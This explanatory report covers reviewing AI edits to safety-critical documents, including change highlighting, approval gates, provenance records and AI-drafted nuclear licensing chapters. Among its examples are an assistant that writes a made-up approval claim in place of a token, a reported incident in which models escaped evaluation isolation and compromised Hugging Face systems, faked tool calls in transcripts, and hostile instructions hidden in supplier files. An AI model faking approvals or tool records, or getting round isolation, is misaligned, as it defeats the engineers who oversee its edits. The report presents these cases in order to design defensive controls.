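> ~~If the air sensor detects a bubble in the line, or if the sensor stops responding, the pump should make sure that the drug flow is stopped within 1 second.~~ **The pump shall stop the drug flow within 1 second of detecting an air bubble in the line.**

The missing condition is on the screen, but it is easy to overlook because the AI reordered the sentence and the display strikes out the whole old sentence, including words that reappear in the new one. A reviewer who counts the conditions will find two in the old sentence and one in the new.

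With deletions hidden, only the new sentence remains:

> **The pump shall stop the drug flow within 1 second of detecting an air bubble in the line.**

This is how Revise would show the edit by default. It hides text that the agent has replaced and shows the new wording in green, so the document reads as it would after acceptance. Text that the agent removes without replacing stays visible, struck through in red. Because the AI rewrote the whole sentence, the reviewer can't see that the words about the sensor failing are gone without clicking on the change, which opens a card with the original text, or turning on the Show Before & After setting. If the AI had deleted only those words, they would have appeared with a red line through them.

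A person checking a requirement needs to see the old text, even if hiding it is convenient for someone polishing a memo. The default could also mislead colleagues who aren't reviewing the document. People with view-only access to a Revise document also see pending suggestions, but they can't open the Review tab, which contains the Show Before & After setting. An engineer who opens the specification to look up a value may find an unapproved one in green in place of the current one. A display style that imitates Microsoft Word would avoid this because it always shows replaced text.

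Suppose the pump edit is number 23 in a batch of forty, and the other thirty-nine only change "should" to "shall". The reviewer opens the first six, finds nothing wrong and presses Accept All. This accepts edit 23 unopened, so it makes no difference whether the display would have shown the old sentence. Revise lets the reviewer hover over the button to preview the result, but the preview wouldn't reveal this mistake because the finished sentence has no visible gap. Afterwards, a line in the chat gives the number of accepted changes and links to them in the revision history, but it doesn't show that the reviewer opened only six.

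Revise also has two pairs of Accept All and Reject All buttons. The pair in the chat covers only the built-in agent's pending changes, while the pair in the Review tab covers every pending suggestion in the document, including those from colleagues, outside agents and imported Word files. A reviewer who has read only the agent's edits could therefore accept a colleague's unread suggestion by pressing Accept All in the Review tab. The Clean Document command can also accept everything pending before a user shares the file, and this cannot be undone.

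At the later review stage, Formwork users submit hazards, requirements and other technical items as a complete list for a product release, never one at a time. Formwork records whether each item is new, modified or unmodified since the previous release, so reviewers can start with the items that changed. The discussion of Claude Code below covers a test of how carefully 1,053 people read when they faced many approvals.

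### What highlighting leaves out

Highlighting can't show a change that the AI should have proposed but didn't. Suppose the pump project's engineers cut a stopping time from 2 seconds to 1 second and ask the AI to update the whole specification. The value appears in five places, and one of them gives it as "2000 ms". The AI updates only the other four. The reviewer sees four highlighted edits, all correct, while the fifth passage looks like any other unchanged text. If the reviewer approves the edits, the specification will contradict itself.

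The reviewer has to look for the omission separately, for example by listing the passages that should change before opening the comparison. A text search for "2 seconds" would miss the fifth passage too, so the list should also draw on the hazard analysis and the trace links.

The comparison also doesn't show which other documents an edit affects. Formwork's AI editor has access only to the open document. In *ChatGPT QMS For Editing Documents (Fix Audit Findings)*, Eidel demonstrates the editor on a real finding from the Berlin medical device authorities. He edits a procedure for monitoring devices after they reach the market, then the monitoring plan. A reviewer couldn't tell from the first comparison alone that the plan also needed work.

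Formwork's chat assistant can also find which tests verify a requirement and which risk controls address a hazard, according to OpenRegulatory's *The AI Assistant*. For the pump requirement, such a search might turn up a test in which someone disconnects the air sensor and checks that the flow stops. The rewritten requirement no longer calls for that test, which is a strong hint that the rewrite lost something. The search only lists the linked items, so someone still has to work out what the edit means for each one.

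Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, tested part of this work on synthetic electrical designs for aircraft. A new version of a design may contain several genuine changes when an engineer's request concerns only some of them. In one of their examples, the request is to reassign a connector pin, but the new version also changes a wire gauge and revises some equipment. Tracing the effects of all three changes would overwhelm the engineer with irrelevant results.

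The benchmark therefore separates choosing the change from tracing its effects. An ordinary program compares the two versions and lists every difference. A language model or a simpler method picks the differences that match the request, or abstains if it can't identify them. Another ordinary program then follows recorded links from the chosen changes to the wires, components, requirements and verification activities they affect, up to three links away.

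Shoaib and colleagues wrote 168 scenarios and tested three small language models on them, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the choices with F1, which combines the share of chosen changes that were right with the share of right changes that were chosen, and has a maximum of 1. Choosing every difference included all the right ones but scored only 0.09, because nearly all the chosen changes were irrelevant. A reviewer reading a comparison that highlights everything has much the same problem of finding the few relevant changes among many irrelevant ones.

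On 96 scenarios in which the request contained some recognisable detail, such as the name of a part, the models did well with four changes to choose from and much worse with 64:

| Method | 4 changes | 16 changes | 64 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Text-matching rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

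The rule in the last row picks a change if the request contains text found in that change and no other on the list. It scored perfectly because of how the researchers built these scenarios. On twelve requests that described a change only through its connections to other parts, the rule scored 0, while the models scored between 0.50 and 0.64.

Tracing was less of a problem. When Shoaib and colleagues repeated the tracing for the same choices on designs with about 1,000 to 100,000 elements, Llama's score for finding the affected elements fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. But the scenarios had complete links. In a real project, an engineer may have forgotten to link a test to its requirement, and no tracing program would find that test.

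The models also often failed to abstain when they should have. In 24 scenarios the request was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, or matched none of the changes. Qwen correctly abstained in ten of these, and Llama and Mistral in none. Making a model abstain whenever the text-matching rule supported none of its choices raised the number to sixteen for each model, but it also increased the share of valid requests on which the models abstained by 16 to 27 percentage points. Even with this rule, each model failed to abstain on four of the six contradictory requests.

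Shoaib and colleagues warn against reporting an abstention or an unusable answer as "no impact", because engineers would think that someone had checked the consequences. An editor with an "affected documents" panel should likewise show when the panel is empty because the AI failed to identify the change.

No independent engineers have judged whether the scenarios are realistic, and each model answered each scenario only once. The models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the scores probably understate what a current assistant could do. The decline between 4 and 64 changes is still a reason to keep batches small when an AI has to work out the effects of an edit. The benchmark didn't test whether people have the same difficulty.

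### Splitting large changes into chunks

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make large AI changes easier to review. They studied program code, where an AI agent may change ten files in response to one request. Seventeen practitioners, mostly software engineers, attended the first workshop, and seven of them returned for a second to sketch a better tool. When the participants grouped the problems of reviewing AI-written code and voted on them, trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". The AI presents its weak and strong passages the same way, so reviewers can't tell which ones need more attention.

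The participants proposed a display with three levels. The top level explains the whole change with diagrams or a guided walk-through. The middle level shows the risk of each file and line, assuming that code people have rarely changed is riskier to touch. It also shows a second AI's verdict as traffic lights. The lowest level splits the change into chunks, each the smallest set of edits that can be applied together with the program still compiling and passing its tests. The display links each chunk to the part of the request that prompted it.

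The researchers built a prototype and showed it to other developers in an animated demonstration. They received 97 survey responses but discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 35 percent had attended an earlier workshop. The chunk level received the highest average rating, 3.91 out of 5, and 63 percent expected the tool to reduce their review effort. None of the respondents used it to review a real change. The study is evidence that developers want chunks, but the researchers didn't test whether chunks help people find errors.

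Documents would need a different definition of a chunk, since a specification has no compiler to show which edits belong together. A project could group the edits that must be made together to keep the documents consistent, such as a new stopping time and the matching change to the test that measures it. In the batch of forty, the thirty-nine changes from "should" to "shall" could form one chunk, leaving the air sensor requirement on its own.

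The result would depend on who or what sorts the edits. If the AI that drafted edit 23 also labels it as a change of wording, the edit will go into the harmless chunk. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues recognise a similar problem with their AI judge, whose verdicts are as opaque as the code it rates. An ordinary program would be safer for this batch. It could replace "should" with "shall" in each old sentence and compare the result with the AI's version. Thirty-nine would match, and the program would send edit 23 to a person for individual review.

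## Blocking automatic commits: the Rivet project and the edit-approval state machine

An editor that shows changes clearly may still let the AI commit them, as Nutrient's toolkit does when an engineer leaves it in Edit mode. The project could add a line to the assistant's instructions, such as "Never change an approved requirement without permission." The assistant would probably obey most of the time, but because it would still have write access to the file, a misunderstanding or a hostile instruction hidden in a supplier's document could lead to an unapproved commit. Removing its account's write access to the approved version would prevent such a commit to that version, even if the assistant misread its instructions.

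Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the possible damage depends on what a system is able to do, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of its capabilities. The argument concerns an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data.

Some controls in the harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools, fall between an instruction and a full block. A hook, for example, is a small program that the harness runs at a set moment and that can refuse a forbidden action. Kainan and Hershman regard these as real controls but point out that the agent's failures can affect them too. A session that never loaded the rule can still produce a change, and nothing in the change shows whether the rule was in force. They would have the platform that merges and releases changes, rather than the harness, decide whether to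 accept them. The platform would block any change whose record is missing or cannot be verified.

They also cite an incident of July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those controls were technical, like a block on automatic commits, which can also fail if an agent finds another route. An assistant that drafts pump requirements has little reason to look for another route, but it could find one by accident if it has more access than it needs.

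### Rivet: separate stamps for proposals and judgments

PulseEngine's *Rivet* is an open-source program that keeps requirements, designs, test specifications and safety analyses as text files in git, a version control system. It checks for broken links between these items and for required items that are missing.

In a design document from April 2026, Rivet's developers accept a common objection to AI in regulated work, that a qualified human still has to sign off, and build their scheme on it. The AI proposes structure, a qualified person is responsible for judgment, and each transition between the two gets a separate stamp that people can review in git.

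For the mock pump, an AI might propose linking the 10-second alarm to the hazard of excessive flow. An engineer would then judge whether an alarm after 10 seconds protects the patient. If one stamp covered both steps, nobody could tell later whether the engineer had made that judgement or had merely saved a file containing the AI's link. Separate stamps also record the order of events. If the AI revises the link after the engineer's stamp, the engineer has not judged the new version and has to look again.

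In Git, every saved change is a commit, even one on a branch, a line of work kept apart from the main version. The commit that matters for an approval gate is the later merge into the main version. A project can protect the main version so that the hosting service blocks the merge until a reviewer approves it or a required check passes.

Stamping edits doesn't provide this protection. An earlier Rivet proposal uses a hook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to stamp each edit with the agent, model and session. The hook runs after the editing tool has finished, so it records a change that already exists. The proposal also includes a rule about review status, but its severity is "warning", which stops a merge only if the project has configured it to. A team that adopted the hook and the rule without protecting the main version could record unapproved commits without preventing them.

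There is little evidence of how Rivet works in practice. PulseEngine runs Rivet's validation as one of the automated checks on Rivet's own repository, but it describes all its work as in progress and refers readers to a preprint for the remaining weaknesses in its gates. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded two stars and no forks for the repository in April 2026, which suggests that few outsiders had adopted it. The design document does not cover the qualification of Rivet itself, so a project that wanted to drop manual checks because Rivet's validation had passed would have to address that separately.

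### The edit-approval state machine

Annenkov (2025), in *Design Notes*, describes a block that applies to each edit instead of each merge. It is one developer's design for code. Annenkov reports no trial of it, and there is no sign that it has become an industry norm. It is useful here because it specifies exactly when an AI may write.

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few fixed states and moves between them only in specified ways. In Annenkov's design, each item that the AI might edit has its own state:

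| State | What the AI can do | What leads to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| **NONE** | Nothing, because the server rejects any edit | The analysis identifies dependencies and risks, and the server sets PENDING |
| **PENDING** | Wait | A person explicitly confirms the edit, and the server sets APPROVED |
| **APPROVED** | Make one edit | The edit succeeds, and the server resets the state |

The server enforces every transition, so the AI can't set a state at will or save an approval for later. To confirm an edit, the person supplies a token, a piece of data that the server checks and the AI can't make up. Any ambiguity resets the state, and the AI has to start again.

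The earlier pump specification can show how this works, although Annenkov didn't design the state machine for documents. Version 1.1 requires an alarm after 10 seconds, but one of the tests and a timer in the design still wait a minute.

The assistant starts with the test. It lists the items that depend on the waiting time and proposes replacing "1 minute" with "10 seconds". The server moves the test from NONE to PENDING. An engineer compares the new value with the requirement and enters a token, and the server moves the test to APPROVED. The assistant makes the edit, and the server resets the test to NONE. The assistant would need a new approval to tidy the same sentence.

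The assistant then tries to change the timer in the design. The timer has its own state, which is still NONE, so the server rejects the edit. The assistant lists the dependencies, and the timer moves to PENDING. The assistant then writes "The engineer has approved updating all the alarm values" in place of a token. The server finds no valid token, so it resets the timer to NONE, and the value in the design stays at one minute.

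The edit was correct, but the server refused it because nobody had approved it. With a valid token, the server would also have let the assistant set the timer to 10 minutes. Annenkov says that the state machine controls procedure and can't prove that an edit is right.

The design would need several additions before it could protect a safety-critical document. Annenkov requires the token only for edits that involve dependencies, renames or declared breaking changes, and doesn't explain how other edits reach APPROVED. A document gate should require a token for every edit, so that the gate doesn't rely on the AI to label its own edits correctly.

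Annenkov also does not tie the approval to an exact text. The engineer could approve "10 seconds" and the assistant could then write something else. The server could prevent this by storing a hash of the approved text (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes) and refusing to apply any text with a different hash. Jarmak uses the same idea when a check rejects an agent's work. The agent's correction gets a new identity, so nobody can confuse it with the rejected version.

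The server must also be the only way to change the document. If the assistant can run commands on the computer that stores the files, it can edit them directly, and their state will remain NONE. Finally, a token shows that someone confirmed the edit, but the signature rules for medical devices also require the signer's identity.

OntoCode's *ADR-0006 — AI changes require preview before apply* sets a similar rule for AI edits to ontologies, which are structured vocabularies. The AI generates a proposal, a program validates it, and a person previews and approves it before the software applies and logs the change. Because validation comes before the preview, the person doesn't spend time on proposals that a program could have rejected. OntoCode's developers accept that this adds a step and slows the handling of large proposals. They have adopted the decision but plan the feature for version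 1.1 or later.

### What to record about each edit

Besides the model, its inputs and the approver, a provenance record for an approval gate should contain the proposed text, the time and the decision. Kainan and Hershman's format for signed records of AI sessions covers the drafting better than the approval:

| Item | In Kainan and Hershman's format | What a document gate should add |
|---|---|---|
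| **Model** | The model requested and the model actually used, both optional | A requirement to fill in both |
| **Inputs** | Prompts and tool calls in session logs, and an optional list of guidelines and other files | The version of each source passage |
| **Proposed text** | A hash of the finished change | Every version shown to the approver, including rejected ones |
| **Approver** | A mandatory owner and optional reviewers | The approver's name and authority |
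| **Time** | The start and end of the work, and when the software created the record | The time of the decision |
| **Decision** | How the process ended, such as "completed" or "failed" | Acceptance or rejection, with reasons |

The two entries for the model are useful because a service may run a different version from the one the user requested. "Completed" does not show that an engineer approved the edit, since an AI can complete a draft that an engineer later rejects. The software also creates the record when a programmer saves the change in git, which may be well before a reviewer sees it, so a later approval would need a separate record.

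Rejected edits are worth archiving too. Without them, nobody can work out how often reviewers reject edits or notice that a new version of the model has raised that rate.

One published set of rules, chevp's *architecture governance*, also requires the approver to give reasons. The AI may mark an item as AI-proposed but must leave the decision fields blank. The approver then records what people believed before the review, what the review found and why this justifies approval. An approval breaks the rules if this evidence is left blank or only repeats the plan's goal. This makes careless approvals easier to spot, but the approver could still ask an AI to write the reasons.

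The software that keeps the record should be out of the agent's reach. After the Hugging Face incident, an independent review cited by Kainan and Hershman found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman suggest several ways to capture a session, including a proxy program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs what passes through. A signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record, so a gate has to stop when the record is missing. They describe these components but don't report results from a working system.

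### Gates that fail open

Suppose a program checks that every proposed edit has an approval record before the merge, and an update makes the program crash whenever it starts. If the platform blocks a merge only when the program reports a failure, every edit now gets through, because the crashed program reports nothing. Engineers call this failing open. The dashboard shows no failures, so the gate appears to be working. A gate that fails closed would block all edits until someone repaired the program, which is inconvenient but makes the problem hard to overlook.

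Jarmak separates two questions about any automated check: whether it ran properly on the right item, and whether it can tell an acceptable item from an unacceptable one. To answer the first, the result should identify the versions of the item and the checking program, and the environment in which the program ran. Otherwise a project might rely on a check that ran before the AI's last revision.

A human review can also have no effect. In what Jarmak calls an advisory review, a change can go ahead even after someone records a rejection. An effective gate connects the decision to a point of enforcement, so a rejection changes what can happen next. Jarmak would also assign responsibility only where control exists. This limits Ji's argument that a named human answers for every assertion in the record, because an engineer whose rejection can't stop a merge doesn't control the result.

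Even when the system requires a reviewer's decision, the reviewer may lack information, for example by seeing a highlighted number without the hazard analysis behind it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises giving reviewers enough context to decide within a set time, and having someone else take over if they are unavailable. However, a gate that approves an edit when the time limit expires fails open, letting the edit through without a human decision.

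The requirements tool req-cli doesn't let an AI agent confirm a hazard and waits for a human to co-sign. A June 2026 review of the tool found that the evidence prepared for one of these signatures contained thin boilerplate that didn't cite the relevant parts of the program. The review flagged this as a minor finding, and the text was replaced before anyone signed. If the text had stayed, the tool would still have blocked the agent, but the signer would have had little to check.

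The approval record may not reveal any of these failures. In a blog post, Voss points out that even if a rule merges a change automatically and nobody looks at it, the change is still recorded as "approved and merged". Such rules are common for routine software updates. A project that keeps safety documents in git should check that none of them applies to those documents.

Jarmak recommends testing a gate by making it fail. For a document gate, a project could try to:

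- merge an edit that nobody has approved
- merge an edit that a reviewer has rejected
- change one digit after approval, then merge
- merge an edit while the checking program is switched off

The baseline should stay the same each time. Req-cli's developers have automated one such test, which checks that the tool won't mark a hazard as verified without a co-signature. These tests take far less work than measuring how well reviewers catch hundreds of seeded errors, and a project can repeat them after every software update.

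### A hazard analysis of the drafting tool

Testing a gate works best when engineers already know how it might fail. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to draft hazard analyses based on Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They then applied STPA to the tool itself to look systematically for such failures.

STPA describes a system as a set of controllers that issue commands, called control actions. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to issue it, issue it when it shouldn't, issue it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. For each unsafe control action, analysts write a constraint that should prevent it.

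In the drafting tool, the controllers were the language model, a set of validators that check its draft, a program that compares drafts from different models, the export gate and the engineer. Distributing a report is one of the control actions. It is unsafe if the validators have found errors that nobody has resolved, so the matching constraint blocks the export. Tetteh and colleagues found other hazards in the same way:

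| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The tool never logs a call to the model | Keep an audit log of every call |
| Two results come from different model versions without anyone noticing | Fix and record the model version |
| The written principles that guide the model change between runs | Fix and record the principles |
| Two models seem to disagree only because they use different labels | Compare the meaning of their answers |
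| Someone emails a report with unresolved errors | Block the export until the draft passes validation |
| A tampered system description steers the analysis | Treat the description as untrusted |

The other two of the eight constraints require a file with each run's settings and a log that, to protect confidential text, stores only hashes of prompts and answers by default. A hash can confirm that a saved prompt is the original but can't be used to recover an unsaved one, so a project that wants usable provenance records would have to switch on the tool's full-text log or keep the texts elsewhere.

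The export gate follows a simple rule:

export allowed = no validation errors, or an override with a written reason.

The tool stores the engineer's reason word for word, so an auditor can find every override. However, the rule accepts any reason that isn't blank, even "deadline". The gate blocks only PDF files and emails. Engineers can always read a failing draft in other formats, which lets them repair it, but they could also copy it into a controlled document.

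The tool can export a draft that has no validation errors without anyone's approval, and none of the eight constraints requires an engineer to accept the analysis first. The validators look for missing parts, vague words such as "adequate", unverified standards and similar faults. A constraint that gave the pump alarm 10 minutes instead of 10 seconds would be specific and measurable, so it could pass. A project that used the tool for controlled documents would have to add its own approval step after validation.

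Tetteh and colleagues first tested whether models would arrive at the eight constraints by analysing the tool. They searched the analyses for keywords that matched each constraint. A pair of strong Claude models covered all eight, while a weaker pair of GPT models covered three. The strong pair also covered all eight for a second tool, a code review assistant. The prompt already contained the eight constraints, which weakens this evidence, but the models didn't simply repeat them everywhere. With the same prompt, 13 analyses of an automatic braking system produced only one match, a false alarm. In a separate comparison without written principles in the prompt, the weaker pair still covered an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs. At least some of the hazards therefore seem to follow from the tool's design.

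A second experiment tested the model on 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a citation or sounding overconfident. Adding 21 principles on how to write a hazard analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe results from 10 to 80 percent. Adding the eight constraints on the tool made no significant difference. Tetteh and colleagues had expected this, because answering a single request doesn't involve the audit log or the export gate. The improved scores are therefore evidence that better instructions help, but they don't show whether the gate works.

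Tetteh and colleagues came closest to testing the export gate through an unplanned failure. During an analysis of ordinary hardware, DeepSeek-V3 gave incomplete answers to eight questions about unsafe control actions. The tool entered each one as "not applicable" and kept a record for auditors. Tetteh and colleagues present this as the safeguards working, since the tool neither crashed nor exported a partial analysis as complete. But a model also enters "not applicable" when its analysis of a control action finds no danger. Shoaib and colleagues warned about the same confusion when a failed search for affected parts appears as "no impact". An engineer who read the draft without the audit record could conclude that the model had found no danger in any of the eight cases.

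## Nuclear licensing documents: an AI draft of 208 pages and its expert review

Change highlighting doesn't help a reviewer much when an AI writes a whole document, because every sentence is new. The reviewer has to compare the draft with its sources. The US Department of Energy tried this with a nuclear licensing document and announced the result in March 2026.

The department authorises demonstrations of advanced reactors, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial ones. A company that demonstrates a design under the department's rules therefore needs a second set of documents before it can sell the reactor. The AI demonstration tested whether an AI could convert the first set into the second.

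### One day of drafting

According to the Department of Energy (2026), Everstar's AI tool Gordian produced 208 pages of licence-application content in one day, a task that typically takes a team four to six weeks. The tool worked from a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, a hypothetical design from the National Reactor Innovation Center at Idaho National Laboratory. A preliminary safety analysis describes a facility and its safety equipment and examines what could go wrong.

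According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the 208 pages made up only chapter 5 of an application. Gordian also had the laboratory's site-wide safety analysis, the analysis for a reactor test facility, federal regulations and the NRC's public document database. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the sources for relevant passages and the model then writes from them. Experts wrote the model's instructions, which required source citations, matched the material to NRC rules, set out what each section required and included routines for checking the output.

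The one day covers only generating the draft. Experts had already written the safety analyses and the instructions, but a company could reuse the instructions for later applications.

### What the expert checked

One expert evaluated the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department reported that the draft showed quality, rigour and depth. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert considered the draft "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first issue of a document, and engineers expect to revise it, so the expert's verdict doesn't mean the draft was ready to submit.

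The department also said that Gordian had "comprehensively identified" missing or incomplete information, but it did not list the gaps. They may have resembled those in an Idaho study that used the centre's generic gas reactor. Engineers there had not yet settled several properties of the core, including the shutdown margin, which measures how far a shut-down reactor is from restarting its chain reaction. A tool that flags such a gap is more useful than one that fills it with a typical value. To show that Gordian had found all the gaps, someone would have to search for them independently and compare the results.

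The department has not published how many hours the expert spent on the review or how many errors the expert found. It also hasn't reported deliberately adding errors to the draft to test the review, so there is no way to estimate how many mistakes the expert missed. Based on the published account, the expert could have spent one eight-hour day on the 208 pages, or about 2.3 minutes per page, or two working weeks, which would be about 23 minutes per page.

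The one weakness it discloses is that Gordian sometimes had trouble distinguishing a safety limit from an operating range. In an invented example, a coolant normally runs between 700 and 750°C, and the safety analysis assumes that it never exceeds 900°C. A draft that gives 900°C as the top of the normal range would let operators run the reactor with no margin. Because 900°C does appear in the cited source, a reviewer who only checked each number against its citation would approve the sentence.

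### Errors in a sister study

Idaho National Laboratory published much more detail about a different tool. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used Microsoft software to draft the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a test facility containing a generic gas reactor. The software ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 and the only one the laboratory's installation allowed for writing text.

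Nuclear safety analysts found that the draft described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other reactor types. One passage gave the reactor's thermal power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can host at most 20. The draft also contained leftover instructions and snippets of conversation between AI agents. These are embarrassing but easier to spot than a cooling system the reactor doesn't have, which reads like an ordinary part of a nuclear safety document.

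In a separate test on one section, Sinha Roy and colleagues compared the Microsoft tool with two newer chatbots. The tool gave the limit on leakage from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, while the design document gave 5,500. No source supported the higher figure, so a check against the sources would have caught it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) both gave the correct limit, but ChatGPT didn't mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when conditions become abnormal. The reviewer would have needed a separate list of what the section should contain to notice this, because checking every sentence in the draft would not have revealed it.

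The researchers also varied how closely a source passage had to match the request before the Microsoft tool could use it. At a threshold of 20 percent, the draft included plausible features, such as secondary control centres, with no clear basis in the sources. At 100 percent, it stayed close to the sources but omitted the wind and snow loads that had appeared at 80 percent. A stricter setting may therefore leave reviewers fewer inventions but more omissions to find. This is only a rough indication, because the researchers judged the differences by reading drafts of a single section.

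### Why a one-day draft doesn't save six weeks

The analysts estimated that the Microsoft tool's draft could save about half the time needed to write the document by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues did not time either method, and they described the draft as a starting point that still needed editing.

The department's announcement gives a similar figure, saying that AI could cut both writing time and regulatory review by as much as 50 percent. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) contains the plan for the Idaho evaluation, which includes the same claim. The plan was first issued in September 2025, before the case study, so the figure was a projection. It called for analysts who had not worked on the original document to score the AI's version against a checklist that included completion time. Department staff would then conduct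 a mock regulatory review. The published results of the Idaho case study include neither a completion time nor a mock review.

The following figures are invented. A company needs 2,000 hours to prepare a chapter by hand, with 500 spent on drafting and 1,500 on review and correction. An AI cuts the drafting time by 96 percent, to 20 hours.

| | Drafting | Review and correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
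| **Written by hand** | 500 hours | 1,500 hours | 2,000 hours |
| **AI draft, same review effort** | 20 hours | 1,500 hours | 1,520 hours |
| **AI draft, review takes a third longer** | 20 hours | 2,000 hours | 2,020 hours |

If the review takes as long as before, the company saves 24 percent overall. If it takes a third longer, the saving disappears. To save 50 percent, the company would also have to reduce review and correction from 1,500 hours to 980. In general, if drafting is a share d of the original work, the AI saves a share s of the drafting and the review grows by a share r, then

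overall saving = d × s − (1 − d) × r.

Here d is 0.25 and s is 0.96, so the company breaks even when r is 0.32.

An AI draft could make the review faster or slower. Citations next to each claim save the reviewer from hunting for sources, and an AI that finds conflicting values in the source documents may prevent a later round of corrections. But the reviewer may have to reconstruct why a chapter treats one system as essential to safety and another as a backup, which a human drafter could explain.

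The regulator's work comes on top of the company's. Sinha Roy and colleagues cite the NRC's review of the NuScale reactor, which took more than 250,000 staff hours and involved about two million pages. A faster first draft does little to shorten such a review unless the application is also easier to check. If companies use the time they save to write longer documents, the regulator's work could grow.

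### Is writing the document part of making the reactor safe?

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to any use of generative AI for licensing documents. They wrote before the Gordian demonstration, but their argument applies to it. They argue that a licence application records how the people responsible for a reactor came to understand its dangers. Engineers identify hazards, compare designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. The document is evidence that they have done this work, and writing it is part of how they do it.

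The British nuclear regulator explicitly requires operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of a site's hazards through systematic assessment. If an AI produces the assessment, the operator may get an acceptable document without gaining that understanding.

Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that review will catch the mistakes. Convincing text can hide a small error or omission, even from experts. They expect that a review careful enough to counteract automation bias would probably take more work than writing the document without AI. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. That experiment concerned software and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about nuclear licensing in 2026. They also cite a 2025 review in which NASA researchers examined proposals to write safety arguments with language models.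 The researchers found no studies that measured the relative costs of different methods or how well people supervise the automation.

Some of their evidence on accuracy is less relevant to Gordian. They point out that GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50 percent on a test of short factual questions, but those scores don't measure how often a newer system makes mistakes when it can look up the answers in a set of engineering documents. The Idaho errors, which include both fabrications and omissions, are closer to the task.

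The Department of Energy hasn't replied to the report directly. Its general position is that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the department wants AI to write first drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them.

Expert validation reasonably addresses the argument about mistakes if the experts have enough time and skill, which the department could show by publishing their review hours and how many deliberately planted errors they caught. It addresses the argument about understanding less completely. An outside expert may understand a chapter thoroughly after validating it, but the operator's own engineers will have to run the reactor. They would learn more by reviewing the chapter themselves and explaining its safety limits without looking at the draft. Even then, reading the AI's version first could make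 them less likely to think of something it left out, as the next section discusses.

The objection is weaker for a conversion than for a new analysis. Experts had already assessed the generic reactor's hazards, and Gordian largely had to reorganise their work for another regulator. An AI that decided which accidents to analyse would take over much more of the thinking. Conversion still requires some judgement, as the confusion between limits and operating ranges shows.

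AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Guerra and Khlaaf both support nuclear energy, and Guerra attributes its safety to the time people spend on licensing and on learning from failures. A complete ban would also prevent engineers from using AI to look for contradictions in documents they wrote themselves. That use carries less risk because the engineers still do the analysis, provided they don't treat a clean result as proof that there are no contradictions.

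### Where operating plants draw the line

Operating nuclear plants use AI mostly to find information. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that the company Atomic Canyon and several industry groups made the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available across the US fleet in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* says one part of NIVA answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. NIVA doesn't approve anything, so an engineer might ask it which standard applies to a valve but would still have to decide whether the valve met that standard.

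IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese news account of an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI that year and that most took it. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said he didn't expect AI to make decisions about running plants, even in the long term, because of the regulation and risk.

The line is less clear for condition reports, the records that workers file when they notice a problem. In an invented example, a plant's software automatically processes 87 percent of 38,000 condition reports, or about 33,000.

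Such software automates a form of screening. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* explains that condition reports cover anything from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced staff read them to judge how serious each problem is, how urgently the plant should deal with it and what action to take. Unlike committing a proposed edit, screening a report doesn't change the plant's licence or safety analysis, but it does affect which problems people examine closely.

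Most reports are probably routine, and automating them could give staff more time for the leaks. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk*, a sales page from a company that makes AI for nuclear plants, assumes 40 reports a day and 15 minutes to screen each one by hand. If software screens half of them, staff save five hours a day. Manual screening can also lead to errors because it is subjective, according to Reuters Events.

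The danger is that the software may treat a serious problem as routine. A worker might report water on the floor beside a pump, which could come from a spilled bucket or a failing seal. If the software classifies the report as housekeeping, the engineers responsible for the pump may not see it for some time. A figure such as 87 percent measures how much of the work the software takes over, not how often it is right.

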